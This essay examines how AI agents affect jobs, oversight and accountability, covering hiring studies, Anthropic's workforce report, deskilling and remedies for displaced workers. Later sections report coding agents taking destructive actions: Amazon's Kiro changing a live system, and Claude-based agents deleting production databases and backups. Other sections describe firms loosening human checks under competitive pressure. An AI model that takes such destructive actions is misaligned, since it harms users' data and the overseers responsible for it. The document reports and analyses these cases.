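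Another finding points somewhat more towards AI as the cause. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. In the economy as a whole, it had hardly changed. It is not obvious why higher interest rates alone would affect beginners more in these industries. But these industries may also have hired the most beginners during the boom.

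### Separating agents from AI in general

Most of these studies can reveal little about agents because of when their data end.

| Study | Data run to | Agentic share of OpenRouter tokens at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hampole and colleagues | 2023 | Not yet recorded |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Late 2024 | Not yet recorded |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Mid-2025 | About 10% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | 64% |
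| Borri and colleagues | July 2026 | 67% |

The Danish study, for example, is good evidence that chatbots had little effect on jobs in their first two years, but weak evidence about agents, because a worker using a chatbot still has to act on each answer.

The payroll records cover both periods, so they offer a rough test. The gap for young workers had reached 15% by July 2025, when agents accounted for only 8% of OpenRouter's tokens, so agents can explain little of it. The gap widened by about 0.5 percentage points a month from November 2022 to July 2025, and by about 0.4 points a month from then until June 2026, when it reached 19%. If agents were sharply reducing the hiring of young people, the gap should have widened faster in the second period.

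This test could miss an effect for several reasons. The causes of the earlier widening, such as the end of the pandemic boom, may have faded just as agents began to have an effect. Employment responds more slowly than job advertisements, because a firm that stops hiring keeps its existing staff. The payroll study groups occupations by their exposure to language models in general, which may be the wrong grouping for agents.

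In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) distinguish what AI could do, what available tools can do, what people use AI for, and what people have delegated to it. To measure delegation, they collected about 888,000 sets of instructions that people had written for agents and published online, and compared them with official descriptions of the tasks in 748 occupations.

The ranking of occupations by how well their tasks matched the instructions was closer to estimates of what AI can technically do than to a ranking by chatbot use. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, delegation was lower where pay was higher, perhaps because the work is hard to specify in advance or because well-paid professionals can decide how much of it to hand over. The people who publish such instructions are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and an instruction file does not show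 how often anyone uses it. Still, a study that ranks occupations by chatbot use could put some of the jobs most affected by agents in its comparison group.

Borri and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring exposure for firms. Their study is the only one of these that separates agents from other AI, and it gives some reason to think that agents have begun to reduce demand for less senior workers at large American companies. The odd pattern across occupations and the steady pace of the payroll gap are reasons not to put much weight on the exact figures. Payroll records from the same 1,784 companies would show whether the firms that advertised fewer jobs also employed fewer people.

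## Whether oversight protects jobs and job losses weaken oversight

Agents that need supervision create some work for people as well as taking some away. In January 2026 Axios wrote that the need for people might keep everyone employed, or might only slow down the gains from AI. But if employers hire fewer people now, fewer may later know enough to supervise agents.

### How much work checking preserves

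Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes by hand, and properly checking an agent's version takes 12. One person can then oversee work that used to take five people. If demand stays the same, four of the five jobs disappear. Keeping all five would require demand to rise fivefold.

| Time to check each task | Tasks one person can check in an hour | Jobs left out of 1,000 if demand stays the same | Demand needed to keep all 1,000 jobs |
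|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 500 | 2 times as much |
| 12 minutes | 5 | 200 | 5 times as much |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 50 | 20 times as much |
| 10 seconds | 360 | About 3 | 360 times as much |

Lower prices may increase demand, but probably not enough to keep all the jobs when checks are very short. If a person costs $1 a minute and the agent costs $6 a task, the price of a task that took a person an hour falls from $60 to $18 with 12-minute checks and to about $6 with ten-second ones. To keep all the jobs, the elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.3 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

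If overseers also reject one task in ten and must redo it by hand, the average task takes 18 minutes of their time, and 300 of the 1,000 jobs remain. More jobs therefore remain when the agent is unreliable, but these extra jobs disappear as it improves.

A legal duty to have a person approve each decision preserves almost no work for people if they can approve with a click. Meaningful review, such as the retailer's 95 hours of reading, preserves more. Still, saving jobs is a poor reason to require a check that catches no errors. Customers would pay for the check and might believe the agent's work was safer than it was.

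The remaining jobs may not suit the people who lost theirs. A firm that employed five junior accountants to prepare accounts may want one experienced accountant to check them.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, a company that makes agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied its workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, internal messages, interviewers' scorecards and 17 interviews with employees.

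Park (2026) reports in the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* that between March 2025 and June 2026, juniors at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Outside the technical departments, juniors remained about a quarter of both hires and staff.

These figures are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year, so Anthropic may well employ more junior technical staff than before. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), technical staff also fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce. If a company with these proportions grew from 1,000 people to 3,000, its junior technical staff would increase from about 128 to 235. It would have about 353 if juniors had kept their old share of technical staff.

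In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers reported hiring less because of AI. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that junior engineers usually carry out well-defined tasks, which agents can now do. Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and the ability to work independently.

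By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 hours in the research organisation. The figure covers only sessions that employees started and directed themselves, adds together the hours of sub-agents, and assumes a 40-hour week for each employee. An employee who kept six agents running throughout that week would reach the six-to-one ratio regardless of how useful the agents' work was.

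Output also rose, with engineers each submitting about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not, and found that adopters went on to add much more code. However, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, so other differences between them may explain part of the gain. People were no more likely to delete or reverse agents' code than code that employees had written, but this comparison misses problems that nobody noticed.

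They may be hard to notice, because people cannot read most of what the agents write. Hochstein reports the study's estimates of how long an employee reading 250 words a minute would take to read a week's output from their agents.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

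An engineer reading for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it. Nobody needs to read every line to oversee an agent well, but at this volume people have to rely on summaries, tests and other agents.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. This "meta-work" includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building tools to monitor them. One team that used to write short texts for the company's website moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude when AI took over that task.

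That team's experience supports the claim that the work people do to oversee agents can replace some of the work that agents take from them. But employees are automating oversight too. Hochstein describes an agent that sorts other agents' requests for attention, and agents that review one another's output.

### Conflicting figures and outside criticism

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, puts the starting share of junior technical hires at "nearly 30%" rather than 27%. It also reports that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. In the study by Wilmers and colleagues, 22% is the share of Claude sessions spent managing agents, which a classifier estimated from 2,000 one-line summaries. If an employee spent half the week in Claude sessions of equal length, managing agents would take up 11% of the week.

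Accounts also differ on when agents' hours overtook employees'. Bot Mutiny gives May 2026, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives March. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, explains that the March figure includes agents that run autonomously. The August ratio of six to one excludes them, so comparing the two would understate how fast agents' hours grew.

The Guardian's article of 23 October 2026 quoted several critics. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, objected that no outside auditor had assessed the findings and that the report reads like something from a company that wants to sell shares. Anthropic was then preparing to list on the stock market. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said it was "shortsighted" to hand software development to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

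Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, questioned the link between AI and job losses in the wider economy. Frank found that job markets exposed to AI began to worsen before ChatGPT appeared, and suggested that some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Posada's objection is a good reason to be cautious about the productivity figures, because Anthropic profits if customers believe them and has not published the raw data. The figures for the fall in junior hiring are probably more reliable, since they come from employment records, but the cause of the fall is less certain. A fast-growing company may want experienced engineers for reasons unrelated to agents. But the share of juniors held steady outside the technical departments, where employees use agents less intensively. This and the managers' answers make AI a more likely cause.

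Few companies have reorganised their work around agents as thoroughly as Anthropic, so its figures may not show what will happen elsewhere. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This pattern resembles the wider American data on young workers, though the companies were all Anthropic's customers.

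### The pressure to check less

In Anthropic's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. If people are the bottleneck, an employer has a reason to hire more of them, but a stronger reason to need them less often. In a ten-hour session with two hours of work and eight of waiting, doubling the agent's speed would save one hour, while halving the waits would save four.

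Waiting is not always a serious problem, because an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee and one person can keep several agents going at once. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But some of the waiting is clearly unnecessary. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a cut finger. Agents that asked only about serious matters would save time without weakening oversight.

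Competition can push firms to cut useful checks as well. Shavit and colleagues call this an adoption race. In their example, agents write code quickly but occasionally introduce serious security flaws. A software company believes a rival is using them unsupervised to release features sooner. It does the same to avoid losing customers, and soon every company's code is vulnerable, though each would have preferred to go more slowly.

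This can happen even if both companies understand the danger. In a hypothetical example, two companies each earn $10 million a year while people check their agents' code. A company that stops checking takes $3 million a year from a rival that continues, but can expect to lose $2 million a year to security failures. If both stop, neither takes sales from the other, but each can still expect to lose $2 million a year to security failures.

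| | Rival keeps checking | Rival stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps checking | Earns $10 million | Earns $7 million |
| Company stops checking | Earns $11 million | Earns $8 million |

The company earns $1 million more by stopping, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both stop and earn $8 million each instead of $10 million. A law that cost a company that stopped another $1.5 million on average would reverse the incentive. Stopping would then earn $9.5 million instead of $10 million if the rival continued, and $6.5 million instead of $7 million if the rival also stopped.

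If security failures cost $4 million a year, stopping would be a mistake even without such a law. The company might still stop, because serious failures are rare and easy to underestimate. Shavit and colleagues warn that competitors under pressure may miss or ignore these failures.

### Loosening oversight in Utah

Oversight can also be designed to decrease over time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot of an AI system from Nolla Health. Since 5 October 2026, the system has been able to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

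Checking a sample of patients instead of all of them greatly reduces the physician's work. At two minutes per prescription, approving 1,000 a week would take about 33 hours, while checking a sample of 20 would take 40 minutes. With a fixed sample, the check would still take 40 minutes if the system treated 10,000 patients a week, so a rise in demand would create no more work for overseers.

Whether this is safe depends on what the reviews find and how much harm a mistake could do. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 500 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams but not for a drug that can kill. A weekly sample of 20 is also slow to reveal new problems. If an update caused errors for 1% of patients, the sample would have an 18% chance of including an affected patient in any one week and an 87% chance over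 ten weeks.

The pilot seems a sensible way to earn trust in a low-risk use. A physician approves each case at first, and the limit on what the system may prescribe remains after the physician stops checking every case. But the pilot's success would also show that the work needs very few doctors.

### Where future overseers would come from

People usually learn to judge work by first doing it. Hochstein argues that if the software industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones. The shortage would take years to appear. A hypothetical profession has 1,000 senior members, 40 of whom retire each year. It takes in 60 juniors a year, and 40 of them become senior after eight years. If employers cut the intake to 20 and the same proportion succeed, only about 13 a year will become senior, starting eight years after the cut.

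The number of seniors stays the same for the first eight years, then falls by about 27 a year, reaching 730 after ten years of decline. If employers respond by hiring more juniors, they have to wait another eight years for the results.

This is a problem only if the profession still needs that many seniors. If agents let each senior oversee much more work, 730 may be plenty. But agents could equally increase the amount of work that needs an expert's judgment, and employers deciding how many beginners to hire today cannot know which will happen.

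Even an employer who expects a shortage may not want to train people. The employer pays juniors while they are slow, and a rival may hire them once they are skilled. Not training juniors, which Baker calls shortsighted, may therefore be reasonable for one company but bad for the industry. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of Anthropic's measures to help its staff directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

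The juniors companies do hire may learn less from their colleagues. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. One senior engineer said that juniors came with questions less often, but acknowledged that AI could answer those questions faster and more effectively (Deseret News, 2025). *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the study, notes that supervising Claude well takes technical skills that people may lose by relying on it.

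### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Some of the best-known evidence of lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. It compared procedures that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

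| Procedures | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The doctors may have come to depend on the system to direct their attention. If so, even people with long experience can lose some skill within months.

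But the study was observational, and something besides the use of AI may have changed. After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas less often than before, even when they used it, although such systems usually help doctors find more. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study is a good reason to test for deskilling elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

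*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of people learning a skill. In the trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers worked on coding tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill an overseer of coding agents needs most.

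The assistant did not make the engineers significantly faster on average, so they learned less and gained little in return. But engineers who asked it to explain ideas tended to do much better in the quiz than those who let it write the code for them.

Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, so their study gives better evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study. But it covered only one short session, and people at work might fill such gaps later. It also tested an assistant that answers questions, and an agent that completes the whole task may leave a beginner with even less to practise.

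### When every copy fails at once

Displacement can also leave too few people to take over in an emergency, however skilled they are. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps a small staff to handle the 1% of cases in which its loan-approval chatbot fails. When a rare fault disables every copy of the chatbot, loan approvals stop.

If the company receives 1,000 applications a day, the staff normally handle ten. Two people who can each process ten a day have time to spare. If the chatbot failed completely, they would need 50 working days to get through one day's applications, and the company would need 100 people to keep up.

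Copies of an agent can fail together because they share the same model, power supply or internet connection. Different companies' agents may also fail together if their developers trained them on similar data. In that case, a company could not easily borrow staff from a competitor, which would have the same problem.

Shavit and colleagues point out that employees who worry about this will find it hard to justify the cost of extra staff, because the danger doesn't show during routine operation. Keeping 98 people idle for years would be wasteful. A backup chatbot built on a different model would cost less, though it might depend on the same power supply. The company could also ask former loan officers who now do other jobs to process applications by hand for a few days a year. Making loan applicants wait might be enough, but a hospital whose agents all failed could not ask its patients to wait.

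Shavit and colleagues warn that, over a longer period, people may lose their expertise in work that agents have entirely taken over. The company could then no longer solve the problem by calling in more people, because few would remember how to assess a loan.

### Training overseers directly

One reply is that people can learn to oversee agents without first spending years in a junior job. Airline pilots practise handling rare emergencies in simulators, and overseers could similarly practise on agents' work that contains known errors and find out immediately what they missed. A trainee could see more serious mistakes in a week than a junior employee might in a year. AI can also help with the teaching, as Anthropic's senior engineer acknowledged.

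This would probably help with errors that trainers can anticipate, but it is less clear whether it can replace experience of the work itself. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programming skill helped people catch hidden defects but experience with agents did not, which suggests that practice at supervising is a poor substitute for being able to program.

Knowledge of the subject also helps people direct agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the field, the more work Claude did per instruction. This finding does not show whether knowledgeable people notice more of an agent's mistakes, but it is another reason to doubt that supervision is a separate skill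 anyone can learn quickly.

Training may therefore have to include some work by hand. Doctors could perform some colonoscopies without AI, and trainee programmers could write some code themselves before asking an agent to review it. If overseers did one task in ten by hand and spent 12 minutes checking each of the others, the average task would take 16.8 minutes of human work instead of 12. At the same demand, 280 of the original 1,000 jobs would remain instead of 200. This would preserve some work and skill, but a firm that did this would spend 40% more on labour than a rival that did not.

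## Who should bear the blame and the losses

Employers decide how many overseers to hire, how well to train them and how many of an agent's requests each must handle. But when an agent does harm, people tend to blame the overseer first. Displaced workers also bear the consequences of decisions that other people made.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

People normally count as responsible for an action only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen differently. Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004) how this works for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible,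 because candles are not supposed to explode.

Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which loses a lot of money. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, and its manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so errors are part of its design. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for these cases, in which nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

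Matthias rejects the idea that a human expert could check a machine's output and take responsibility for it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer, which exists for places that have no expert. If every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. Many firms have nevertheless assigned a person to oversee their agents, often without giving that person the time or information to control them. The responsibility gap then seems closed because someone has signed the approval, but that person may have had little control over what the agent did.

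The argument also seems to prove less than Matthias claims. The lift's maker can predict that somebody will be stranded, even if not which executive. Matthias concedes that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. People who knowingly impose a risk on others can owe them something if harm results, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. Victims can also be compensated when nobody deserves blame, since, as Matthias notes, society already spreads the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance.

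### Blame that falls on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and a misleading reading from another tank led the operators to shut off pumps that could have helped. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but the people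 who designed the control room and those who cut corners on maintenance had contributed to them.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. US accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to keep them from growing complacent when the car drove itself. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

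Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles for a person in the loop, including correcting errors, slowing a system down, protecting the dignity of the people it affects and being accountable. They warn that a person in the accountable role may be there as a "fall guy" for the organisation or the developer. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes on legal and moral responsibility without any real ability to affect the outcome.

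The case of the destroyer USS John McCain shows how well blaming the person in charge can protect everyone else. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had let sailors transfer steering control without realising it, and the notice showing which station was steering was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

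None of this proves that the Navy, or anyone else, planned to use a person as a shield. Firms seldom record such a motive, and Crootof and colleagues expect designers to be reluctant to admit it. They therefore want lawmakers to state what a person in the loop is for, or make firms do so. A firm that says its overseer corrects errors would then have to let the overseer change the result. Crootof and colleagues also suggest that a person may legitimately be responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. This test is useful because it applies whatever the firm intended.

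When an agent is involved in a failure, a company can blame the people using it, as Amazon did after an outage at its cloud business in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes without oversight, and the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls (CRN, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide what it may do (PYMNTS, *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*).

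Amazon may be right about the immediate cause, but the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and Amazon required a second engineer's review only afterwards. Amazon was both the engineers' employer and the agent's developer, so calling the cause "user error" drew attention away from it in both roles. According to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), when Amazon reviewed a later series of outages in March 2026, an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

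### Somebody has to answer

Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm from an agent. This is a practical reply to Matthias. The entity can be a person or a company, but never the AI system alone, and nobody has to show that it could have predicted the harm. The principle is meant to give someone a reason to prevent harm as cheaply and effectively as possible.

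The principle alone sets only a minimum, which a company could meet by naming its most junior overseer. That would go against the reason for the principle, because an incentive works only on someone who can act on it. Threatening an overseer who cannot tell what a command will do does not make the command safer, but making the employer pay gives the company a reason to buy better backups. The principle therefore needs a second rule, such as Crootof and colleagues' test, to decide who should answer.

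Shavit and colleagues also suggest giving each agent an identifier that traces it to its user, at least for high-stakes transactions. This would help a victim find someone to hold accountable. In a company, though, the identifier could point to the employee whose account started the agent and not to the manager who set its permissions.

### The 200th approval of the day

Suppose an employee of an online shop supervises an agent that removes old test systems. Her 200th approval request of the day is to run a cleanup script on a server identified only by a code. She approves it, as she approved the 199 harmless requests before it. The script deletes the live database of customer orders, and the shop loses $80,000.

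She had the power to refuse but lacked the information, because the code did not show that the server was live, and she had perhaps 20 seconds to spare. Whether she had the judgment depends on her training. Under Crootof and colleagues' test, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the loss. That would change if the prompt had clearly shown that live customer data would be deleted, or if she had broken company rules by giving the agent a password it was not supposed to have.

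| | Owed before the deletion | Owed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Reasonable care; a question when a request is unclear; a warning if the workload is too high | A prompt report and an honest account |
| Employer | A manageable number of prompts; training; no access to live data for a cleanup agent; tested backups | Compensation for customers; a review that covers its own choices |
| Developer | Prompts that state what a command will do; extra protection for deletions; honest figures on how often approval fails | Help with recovery; a correction; a share of the cost if its design contributed |

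The employer's share is the largest, because it could foresee the accident in a way that the employee could not. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 is destructive and employees catch four out of five. An employee who handles 200 prompts a day will let one through about every 500 working days, and a firm with 50 such employees should expect one every ten working days. The firm can therefore know roughly how often the damage will happen, even though no employee can know which prompt will cause it. This also answers Matthias's worry about prediction, at least for harms common enough to count.

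Employers might object that overseers who face no consequences will stop reading, which is a reason to keep some duty of care and to discipline someone who ignores a clear warning. But this only weakly justifies punishing an overseer for a mistake that her workload made likely, especially since fear of punishment could lead her to hide the deletion while the data could still be recovered.

The developer of an agent cannot know which of a customer's servers is live, so it should not pay for every deletion the agent makes. But if the developer's own tests show that people approve most of the dangerous commands, it cannot fairly treat an approval as proof that the user accepted the risk. The developer may still pay nothing. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, explains that contracts limiting liability help to distance the organisations that make AI products from the harm they cause.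 It proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to the humans outside it.

A deletion in February 2026 shows how much the overseer's position matters. The software engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from an existing course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Later the agent replaced a file describing his systems with an older one that included the live platform, and he did not notice. He then let it run a command that destroyed everything the file described, including two and a half years of students' work. Amazon restored the data a day later. "This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

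That seems largely fair, because Grigorev chose the arrangement, could have changed it and would have kept the savings. None of this was true of the shop's employee, who only clicked the last button.

An owner may not be the only one at fault. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up, in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder blamed the surrounding systems, including those of the cloud company Railway, more than the model. Railway let a single request erase the data without confirmation and stored the backups in the same place as the data. The founder had an interest in blaming a supplier, but a confirmation step or a separate backup would have protected the data whatever the agent did.

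### What displaced workers lose

The accountability principle covers direct harms, so it offers no remedy to someone whose job disappears because an agent works well. Suppose an insurer brings in agents and dismisses 40 of the 100 claims handlers in one office. Customers get cheaper insurance and shareholders get higher profits, while the handlers suffer several kinds of loss.

The 40 workers who are replaced lose income, perhaps even after they find new jobs, since those may pay less. The 60 who stay lose bargaining power, because the insurer can now threaten to replace them too. Some in both groups lose standing and a sense of purpose, if they were proud of being able to tell genuine claims from false ones. Unless the insurer consulted them, none of the 100 had a say in the decision. People who would have joined next year also lose an opportunity, perhaps without ever knowing it.

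Losing a job does not by itself show that anyone acted wrongly. Businesses are normally entitled to change how they work, and the handlers had no right to keep customers paying more for ever. Their better argument is that if a change makes society richer overall, it seems unfair to leave a few thousand people to bear the losses, because those who gain can afford to compensate them. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) similarly describes the central challenge as making sure the gains are widely shared.

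### Whether work has value beyond pay

Replacing displaced workers' income would not make up for everything they lose. *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (Gheaus and Herzog, 2016) argues that people also seek excellence, social contribution, community and recognition at work. A claims handler, for example, can become very good at a difficult job, help people after a fire, have colleagues and earn respect. People can find these goods elsewhere, but most adults have to spend much of their waking life earning a living, so work is their best chance of finding them. The paper concludes that access to these goods is a matter of justice, as pay is.

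Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people and that society should welcome its decline. His reasons are that employers have great power over their staff, many jobs are insecure, and work takes time that people could use for things they value more. On this view, defending jobs because they bring community amounts to praising people for making the best of a bad arrangement. But Danaher worries that machines could also take away chances for achievement outside work, and he suggests that games and virtual worlds could supply new ones.

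A famous study gives some reason to doubt that free time is enough. When the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed, most families lost their income from work. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933), in *Marienthal*, found that people borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more free time and the library had stopped charging. But the villagers were also poor and anxious, and they had not chosen their leisure. The study is therefore better evidence of the harm of unemployment than of how people would live with a secure income and little need to work.

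The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gheaus and Herzog's argument depends on people having to work for a living, while Danaher describes a future in which they do not. A handler whom the insurer dismisses this year still has to work for a living. Instead of dismissing 40 people, the insurer could employ all 100 for three days a week, which would give everyone more free time and leave nobody without colleagues. However, their pay would fall by 40% unless the insurer shared the savings with them.

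### Whether displacement by agents is morally different

Displacement by agents does not seem to be a new kind of wrong to the individual. A weaver who lost a trade to the power loom could have made all the same complaints as the claims handler. Crootof and colleagues point out that the original Luddites objected to how factory owners treated workers and to the loss of employment, not to technology as such.

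Agents could still make the old wrongs worse, because displaced workers may have fewer other occupations to move into. Workers may also lose political influence. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the work stops, and a government that no longer depends on wage taxes may have less reason to listen to wage earners.

Workers have also helped to build the agents that replace them. Developers train models on people's writing and code, and may also use corrections from the staff who supervise the agents. Factory owners also copied skilled workers' methods, but they could not copy so much from so many people at such low cost. This strengthens workers' claim to a share of the gains, though any one person's contribution would be hard to measure.

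Another difference is that some developers, including Anthropic, openly predict the harm. Like the shop that can predict its deletions, a company that expects a loss and goes ahead has a stronger duty to prepare for it than one that did not foresee it. Foresight does not, however, make a developer responsible for every employer's decision.

### Matching remedies to losses

Most proposals address one loss better than the others.

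| Remedy | Income | Bargaining power | Standing and purpose | A say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Replaces part of a pay cut | Little effect | Makes a new job easier to accept | None |
| Basic income | Gives everyone a minimum | Makes a bad job easier to refuse | Pays for other pursuits but does not supply them | None |
| Retraining | Helps if there are jobs to move to | Helps while the new skill is scarce | Can lead to a new occupation | None |
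| Worker ownership | Pays a share of profits | Some, if workers hold enough shares | May give a stake in the firm's success | Only if the shares carry votes |
| Notice and consultation | Gives time to look for work | Gives a chance to negotiate | Shows some respect | Yes, usually without a veto |
| Taxes on automation | Only if the revenue goes to workers | May slow replacement | May preserve some jobs | None |

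Wage insurance pays people who take a worse-paid job. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes it among measures for milder disruption, and Lichtenberg reports that Amodei called for it in June 2026. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade has paid people aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A handler whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would have received $8,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligible people returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. But wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find a new job or graduates who have never had one.

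A basic income would reach them. Amodei proposes one in case AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, to be funded by a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). A tax on AI companies would cost Anthropic money, which makes the proposal more credible. But paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, so a tax on AI developers alone could not fund it unless they grew enormously.

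Some supporters dislike tying basic income to forecasts about jobs. BIEN's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) argues that the strongest case for basic income never depended on paid work disappearing, but that AI has made it more urgent. In the largest recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group and did not move into better jobs. The money did not lead many people to stop working, but it did not visibly improve their bargaining power either. A payment for life might do more, because people could afford to turn down bad jobs indefinitely.

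A basic income would not restore a lost occupation either. According to Business Today's *We should do everything we can to prevent it* (2026), Amodei accepts that society must also protect people's sense of purpose, dignity and agency. In Platformer's *An economist’s case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the economist Edwards objects to treating workers as if they will never work again. Edwards would first overhaul unemployment insurance and healthcare, partly because the United States already does too little for people without work. Anthropic also puts expanded unemployment insurance first if unemployment reaches 10%.

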